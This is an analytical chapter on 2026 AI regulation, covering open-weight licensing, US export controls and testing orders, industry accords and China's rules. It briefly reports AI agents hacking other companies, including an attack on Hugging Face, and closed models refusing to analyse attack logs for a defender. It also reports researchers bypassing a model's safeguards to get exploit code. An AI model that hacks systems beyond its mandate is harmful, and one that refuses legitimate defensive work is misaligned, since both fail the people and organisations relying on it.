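IBM, which sells software and consulting, is less hostile to regulation. At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Altman proposed a licensing agency, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI that are strictest for the riskiest uses. That December, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and other organizations that promotes open development.

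The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, wants much less regulation than IBM does. In June 2023 its co-founder Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's terms and described the executives who wanted licences as bootleggers. He thought large companies, start-ups and open-source developers should all be free to build AI as fast as they could.

Hugging Face has asked for rules to be adjusted more often than removed. In July 2023 it joined GitHub and others in urging EU legislators to tailor the AI Act's obligations to open-source projects. Cohere, which has criticised compute thresholds, sells models to businesses and publishes some weights for non-commercial use.

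Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, so it gains from almost any new model, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. It also has the most to lose from limits on chip sales. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls a failure, whereas Zuckerberg wants to keep them.

### Why published weights are hard to license

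When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved very little.

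A regulator can license a closed model provisionally, watch what happens, add conditions and withdraw permission if something goes wrong. With an open-weight model, it can decide only once, before release. It also has to judge more than the submitted model, because users can retrain the weights to remove safeguards. The regulator may therefore learn little from testing the original model about the version an attacker will use.

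Liability is also harder to assign for open models. Suppose a stranger retrains an open model to write malicious code, a hosting company runs it, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The original developer has no record of the criminal's requests and could not have refused them. If courts hold the developer responsible anyway, small developers may stop publishing weights, but if they don't, the hospital may have nobody to sue except a criminal it cannot find. The provider of a closed service has account records and can cut off a customer, so a court can more reasonably ask why it didn't.

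The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. A developer that had published its model's weights could shut down only the copies it runs itself.

### The arguments and the replies

Most of these companies eventually signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Cohere, Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Mistral, which had earlier campaigned against parts of the EU AI Act.

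The signatories worry mainly about concentration. They argue that if society relies on a handful of closed models, a single failure does more damage, competition weakens and a few providers control a critical technology. Someone who believes AI is very dangerous can also hold this view, since the danger is a reason not to leave the technology to three companies. The June order gave the signatories an example, because one government letter cut off customers worldwide from two leading models.

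But publishing weights helps attackers as well as defenders. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, doubted that defenders would always gain more. He feared that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

The signatories also argue that outsiders can study open models, find their faults and develop safeguards. Open models had just helped Hugging Face investigate an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the company first asked closed commercial models to analyse the attack logs. They refused on security grounds, Axios reported, so it used open models that it could run itself.

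Closed developers can partly fix this by giving trusted defenders fuller access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, though the developer then decides whom to trust. The signatories' comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. The owner of a web server wants security fixes and installs them, but someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon will keep the copy that hasn't been fixed.

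Opponents of licensing say it would entrench the leading developers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has warned of regulatory capture and said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This does not fully answer the objection, because an industry can thrive even if newcomers cannot enter it. For example, American air travel grew enormously in the decades when the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new trunk airline.

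Exempting weaker models is a better answer, and Amodei supports it. It would spare nearly all start-ups and university researchers, but not a company that wanted to publish the weights of a model close to the frontier. The EU AI Act similarly exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but applies its full duties to those that pose a systemic risk (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

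Finally, many of these companies want the law to govern what people do with AI instead of the models. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This suits a bank's lending decisions or a hospital's diagnoses, where a regulator can find the user and order a correction. But it works badly for biological weapons, which are already illegal, because if legislators wait for a demonstrated attack, the weights that made it possible will already be in circulation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a middle position and argues that rules should depend on a model's capability, its risks and whether the controls are enforceable, not on openness alone.

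The best argument against a purely American licence is that it would not bind foreign developers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one until two American releases that October. An American licence would have left people free to download all of them. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China has no interest in AI-made biological weapons either.

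### The dispute of July 2026

The letter was a response to Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that came close to the American frontier in mid-July. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

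Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. OpenAI's spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted open models to fit within a national framework but had not explained how that would work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for either.

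The letter appeared on Friday 24 July with 25 signatories, and Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend. They gave up little by signing, since the letter didn't require anyone to publish a frontier model and both companies already offered smaller open ones. The letter defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a legitimate concern, so OpenAI could sign without dropping its complaint. Still, both companies sell access to closed models, and cheaper open ones could cut their profits.

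Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply published on the Monday, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or the Chinese army. He instead called for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

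The two sides agreed on more than their quarrel suggested and differed mainly over the tests, which could amount to a ban on the strongest open models. If a model has to stay safe even after strangers retrain it, and nobody knows how to ensure that, every capable open model will fail. Amodei wanted the tests to settle the matter and pointed to research, some of it Anthropic's, on training methods that might make open weights safer. The businesses of open-model developers would then depend on that research succeeding.

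Anthropic sells only closed models, so critics could easily read its position as self-interest. Amodei rejected the measure that would have protected its sales most directly, which rules out the simplest version of that charge. But the chip controls and the action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so self-interest remains a possible motive.

Supporters of open weights prevailed at first. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House showed companies a voluntary scheme for checking the hacking abilities of advanced models, and that the scheme exempted open-weight models. Nobody can switch these models off, whereas owners of closed models can. Open models were still less capable than the best closed ones, which gave officials a reason to concentrate on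 closed models. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

On 10 August Zuckerberg set out a theory of AI safety in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks nobody can build a single superintelligence that is good for everyone, because people want incompatible things, so he argues that safety has to come from a balance of power in which many people and institutions have capable AI and keep one another in check. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

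The analogy relies on the court, which provides a judge, rules of evidence, a turn for each side and often a chance to appeal. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle an engineered pandemic or another harm that society could not learn from and correct.

On biology, Zuckerberg observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control the physical production of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases begin to appear, he would change the strategy. The developer of a closed model could then add safeguards for every user the same day, but the developer of an open model could add them only to its next release.

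His main proposal for government is that leading developers share checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, and send engineers to help officials use them. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public got the finished model. They would see models earlier than under Hassabis's plan, but they could not refuse a release, and a partly trained model may lack some of the finished model's abilities.

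Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review period. He argues that competitors copy innovations within months, so a policy that delayed American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. He accepts that developers with a longer lead might sometimes take more time to deal with new risks. Within Meta, independent directors would approve the safety criteria and check each release against them. This is a stronger check than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but it is Meta's own rule, and Zuckerberg controls Meta.

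His theory is weakest on recursive self-improvement. He accepts that an AI system improving its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware. A system that started with 1% of the world's compute would then have the equivalent of 100 units against everyone else's 99, which would end the balance. He proposes that several developers spend enough on self-improvement to keep up with one another while devoting most of their compute to people's own goals. This works only if they make the same discoveries at about the same time. It also gives each of them a reason to join the race that Amodei wants to slow.

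Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked how Meta expected to control far more capable systems when AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's version. Both comments appear in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). There was also disagreement inside Meta, where Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, had signed the July petition to pace the frontier.

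Platformer also complains that the proposals match Meta's commercial interests, and many do. Legal protection for distillation would help a company that was catching up, and chip controls would slow Meta's Chinese competitors. But Zuckerberg also opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which compete directly with Meta's.

### What Meta publishes and what it keeps

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a good future with AI. A year later he said Meta would have to be "rigorous" about what it opened and that it had never opened everything, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. Since then Meta has generally kept its best models closed.

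| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Open |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed at release |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open, with restrictions |

Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model when it came out. Meta gave it extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without other guardrails, and recommended that anyone deploying it add their own. Lambert thinks it is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already superseded. Its licence includes an acceptable-use policy and requires companies with monthly revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement before using it in their products. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms.

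In a September interview reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for developers to train more advanced models and not release them. Meta released Muse Wonder the following month, but only as a service, so many people can use the model but Meta can still change or withdraw it. The July letter warned about this sort of control.

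Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, said the company generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons. By citing security, Meta concedes part of Anthropic's case, though it wants to decide for itself which models to withhold. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep models closed that it lacked in 2024, when Zuckerberg could say that selling access to models was not its business. It now sells access to developers and charges $20 or $100 a month for the better versions of its Muse assistant.

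Meta's record counts against prediction 3, that trailing developers favour a cap at the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown in October, after Muse Wonder had brought Meta close to the leaders. A company that expects to overtake the leader is an exception to the prediction, because it has no use for a cap. In August, Zuckerberg had told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that Meta was very close to having much stronger models. The exception is harder to apply to the end of 2025, when Meta was 22 points behind and only its spending suggested that it would catch up.

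## The United States government: restraint on rivals, freedom at home

The Trump administration's main argument against regulating AI developers is the one Zuckerberg made, that even a month's delay could endanger America's lead. But the US government has imposed binding limits on AI since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to restrict the computing power that Chinese developers could buy. From October 2023 to January 2025, the government also placed a light legal duty on American developers. The table compares the foreign and domestic halves of the policy.

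| Date | Towards rivals | At home and in international forums |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce requires licences to sell China the best AI chips and chipmaking tools | White House publishes a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" |
| October 2023 | Commerce extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to escape them | Biden orders developers to report large training runs and safety tests |
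| January 2025 | Biden issues a worldwide licensing rule for chips | Trump revokes the reporting duty |
| February–May 2025 | Trump blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China but drops Biden's worldwide rule | US refuses to sign the Paris summit declaration |
| August–September 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales for 15% of the revenue | US rejects central UN control of AI |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 for 25% | Trump orders action against state AI laws |
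| June–July 2026 | Commerce bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Trump sets up voluntary testing; OpenAI limits a release at the White House's request |
| September–November 2026 | Commerce restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies | Six companies sign a voluntary accord |

### How the chip controls work

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping a listed product abroad, and the Commerce Department normally refused licences to ship the best AI chips to China. The 2022 rule covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made versions that exchanged data more slowly but computed about as fast as the originals, and sold them to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

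In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on a score for computing speed:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 scores roughly 15,800 because it performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. It trains new models slowly, but its fast memory lets it run finished ones well.

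In its final days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls on China. His officials stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025, then let them resume in August in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200's performance score is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the export limit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued in July that selling China chips a few steps behind the best would keep its developers dependent on American technology.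 These sales might hurt Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, but they also give Chinese AI developers more computing power and a better chance of catching up.

The department tightened the controls again in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

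The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), reported that the aim was to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt, but exporters must report the sales. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

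### Fewer rules at home, and two refusals abroad

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 constrained American developers much less than the chip controls constrained Chinese ones. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Republicans and the industry considered even that an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

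Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and three days later made American dominance in AI the official goal. America's lead over China had barely changed during 2024, so it cannot explain the change in policy.

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also made a version of Stigler's argument, saying that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

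The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The General Assembly had just created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but neither could restrict developers.

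Prediction 5 was that a leading state would refuse limits if it could not verify other states' compliance. These refusals are poor evidence for it, because the Paris declaration contained no binding limits to verify and Kratsios objected to central control itself, no matter how well anyone could check compliance.

Three days after announcing the H200 sales in December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump also told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He argued that America was in a race with its adversaries and that its companies could not win under 50 different sets of rules.

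### The lead as the safeguard

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made this argument most starkly. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Trump made much the same case on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*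 (2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson was more receptive. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" to keep AI from getting out of control, and he proposed one big meeting of the industry's leaders. But he said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security, and he largely deferred to the White House.

Bessent told Congress on 15 September that America needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). A day later he said the United States was still the leader and was open to discussing shared risks with Beijing. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo 2026) reported that the administration had nevertheless flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down.

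A lead can protect a country by keeping a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, which is Bessent's concern, and by giving the country time to make its own systems safe. The country gets that time only by giving up some of its lead. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, even a leader that considers defeat as bad as disaster does best to use its whole lead for precautions. If it uses none of its lead this way, the lead does nothing to prevent an accident.

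A one-year pause by the United States alone could use up its whole lead over China. A month of testing before release would use far less, and a duty to report test results almost none. The argument is therefore strong against a long unilateral pause but weak against the reporting duty that Trump revoked. It is also hard to reconcile with the H200 sales, which put the lead at risk without making anyone's models safer.

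David Sacks, the White House adviser, replied to the executives that they set the pace of development and so could simply agree not to build superintelligence. His post, quoted by Superville and Tang, leaves out both the disadvantage of stopping alone and the antitrust risk of agreeing to stop together.

### Testing by invitation

Trump had already accepted some oversight of frontier models by then, signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he "didn't like certain aspects" of an earlier draft. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to that draft, and the final order was narrower (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026)).

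The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

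A model would not be covered for being dangerous in some other way, such as being able to help make a biological weapon. Developers could also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that refusals, narrow criteria or too short a review could leave gaps. The 2023 order required less government testing, but developers could not opt out of reporting.

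One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or official clearance before release. The clause left officials' powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to impose a licence.

### A licence by letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

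The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

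Mayer Brown's lawyers found the order legally novel because the Commerce Department appeared to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time, and remote use of the model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was generally not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

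The order also applied to foreigners everywhere, although one of the provisions Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. In practice, the order cut off American users too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the result as a technology withdrawn worldwide by a secret letter sent without warning.

Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should block models only through a transparent process set out in law. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than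 99% of the time. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

OpenAI's case involved no legal order. The White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this should not become the long-term default.

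About 20 partners had access from 26 June until the general release on 9 July. CAISI tested the model in the meantime, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but the White House told Axios that it had neither approved nor disapproved it. OpenAI could legally have refused the original request, but the Commerce Department had demonstrated its power over a competitor two weeks earlier.

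Biden's order had required developers to report whether users could bypass a model's safeguards. Axios points out that this kind of weakness led to the Anthropic order. A source told Axios that an agreed way to judge how serious such weaknesses were might have made the export controls unnecessary. There was no agreed method, and the administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting requirement to free developers, imposed a stricter restraint on Anthropic than Biden had placed on any developer.

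### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said America was "leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

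Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should have when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
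3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

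If an outside auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the auditor tells the board committee, which should have the problem fixed. If the committee lets the company release the model anyway, the accord gives officials no power to stop it. Amodei and Altman had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and Zuckerberg had given independent directors a role in Meta's releases. The accord was probably a bigger commitment for Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but had not made a similar promise.

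Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord could still influence companies that fear another letter from the Commerce Department, but only if officials are willing to send one.

The accord therefore consists of voluntary pledges, as does the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409. The order to Anthropic was the only binding restraint that Trump's administration placed on American frontier developers in 2026, and it lasted 18 days for Fable. It restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training better ones. Officials have shown that they will restrain an American company when they think foreigners might exploit its model, but they have accepted no limit on how quickly the United States develops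 AI. In November Bessent described a new dialogue with China on testing and serious incidents, but it involved no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

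## China: safety rules at home, no slowdown on American terms

Unlike the United States, China normally requires its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), to approve the model behind a chatbot before a company can offer the chatbot to the public. Yet when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry warned against fear-mongering. A government can consistently want such rules and reject a slowdown, because the rules mostly control the content models produce for Chinese users, while a slowdown would limit how capable the models become.

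### Approval before release

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, China's main law on the subject, took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep out content that threatens state power or the socialist system, train on lawfully obtained data and protect users' personal information. If the service could sway public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the company must also assess its safety and register its algorithm.

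Registration is formally a filing, but it amounts to a licence for release. The company sends its own test results to the CAC's provincial office, regulators test the model themselves, and the company can release it to the public only if the regulators are satisfied.

A technical document from February 2024 sets out what a developer has to demonstrate. It lists 31 kinds of risk, most involving banned content, discrimination or violations of people's rights. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of another set it ought to answer. The second requirement stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

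No American law goes this far, but the Chinese licence depends on who will use a model, not on compute or dangerous abilities as in the licences Altman and Amodei proposed. A start-up with a weak public chatbot needs approval, while a large company can train a far stronger model and use it in-house without any. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and explicitly exempted research and internal use. China's best model was then well behind GPT-4, and regulators seem to have been wary of holding Chinese developers back.

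The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are also law. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must have a noticeable label, and the file must carry hidden data identifying the company that produced the content. Social media platforms must check for this data and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. These disclosure duties apply to companies of every size.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, by contrast, is guidance. TC260, a national standards committee, issued it on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). That was two days after Amodei's essay, but the timing was routine, since the committee had published the previous version in the same week of 2025. The previous version introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The new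 one puts more weight on matching precautions to the grade, and covers everything from training data to the supply chain.

Under the framework, companies assess their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's state radio, an official at a CAC technical centre said China still urgently needed regular specialist tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Google's FARO plan has a similar structure and would also start with few means of enforcement.

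The guidance is also where Chinese officials most directly address the dangers that worry Amodei. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in a new standards roadmap about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The binding rules barely address either risk. They apply to services for the public in China, so they do not clearly cover model weights that a Chinese developer posts for foreigners to download.

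A comprehensive AI law could close such gaps. China's cabinet included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on a law (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

### The right to develop

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States extended its chip controls. The initiative says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which plainly include export controls.

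The initiative calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, says AI must always remain under human control, and supports United Nations discussions on creating an international body to govern AI. But it sets no limit on capability or compute.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published a plan for winning the AI race. Its 13 points include shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, help for poorer countries and sharing information about threats. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and listed a chip shortage among the obstacles to its development.

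OpenAI's founders had proposed in 2023 an agency that would inspect developers and restrict deployment. The organisation Li proposed would instead promote cooperation, spread the benefits of AI and align countries' rules. It would therefore put little burden on Chinese developers, and governments without frontier developers of their own might find it more useful than an inspection agency.

Xi himself gave the keynote at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference as a crucial venue for presenting an alternative model of global AI development. Xi called for AI to help drive shared prosperity in all countries (Li 2026, *Hong Kong can serve as a 'launch pad' for AI firms*).

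Open weights make that offer more credible. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese developers publish their weights and that people had built more than 100,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A developer in Jakarta can use Qwen without anyone's permission, whereas in June 2026 a single American letter cut off foreign customers from Anthropic's best models. Publishing weights is generous, but it also helps Chinese companies win users abroad.

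### The reply to Amodei

When asked on 14 September 2026 about the American executives' calls to slow down, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). He did not mention a slowdown or say whether China might accept one on other terms.

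Guo was more conciliatory the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that because AI is moving so fast, it is all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep it from getting out of control. He said China gives development and security equal weight and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone.

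The commerce ministry had made a harsher statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, just after American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called the accusation baseless and further evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if American officials acted against Chinese developers. In July it had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" in the same dispute (Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026)).

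The most substantial Chinese objection is that Amodei's plan contradicts itself. He wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but also that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, contrasted the two statements in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The article is state commentary, but Amodei did write both. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to frontier compute (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

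The objection matters because chip controls can make a slowdown worse for the rival than an ordinary freeze. In the earlier worked example, slowing everyone to half speed left the gap at 20 points. If chip controls also cut the rival's pace from five points a month to three, the gap grows to 32 points after six months.

Amodei could answer that the United States can safely slow down only with the controls in place, and that China would benefit from the lower risk of an American accident. But China would get that benefit even if it refused to take part. To persuade China to restrain its own developers, the United States would have to offer something it could withhold. Chips are the obvious candidate, but Amodei's plan rules out offering them.

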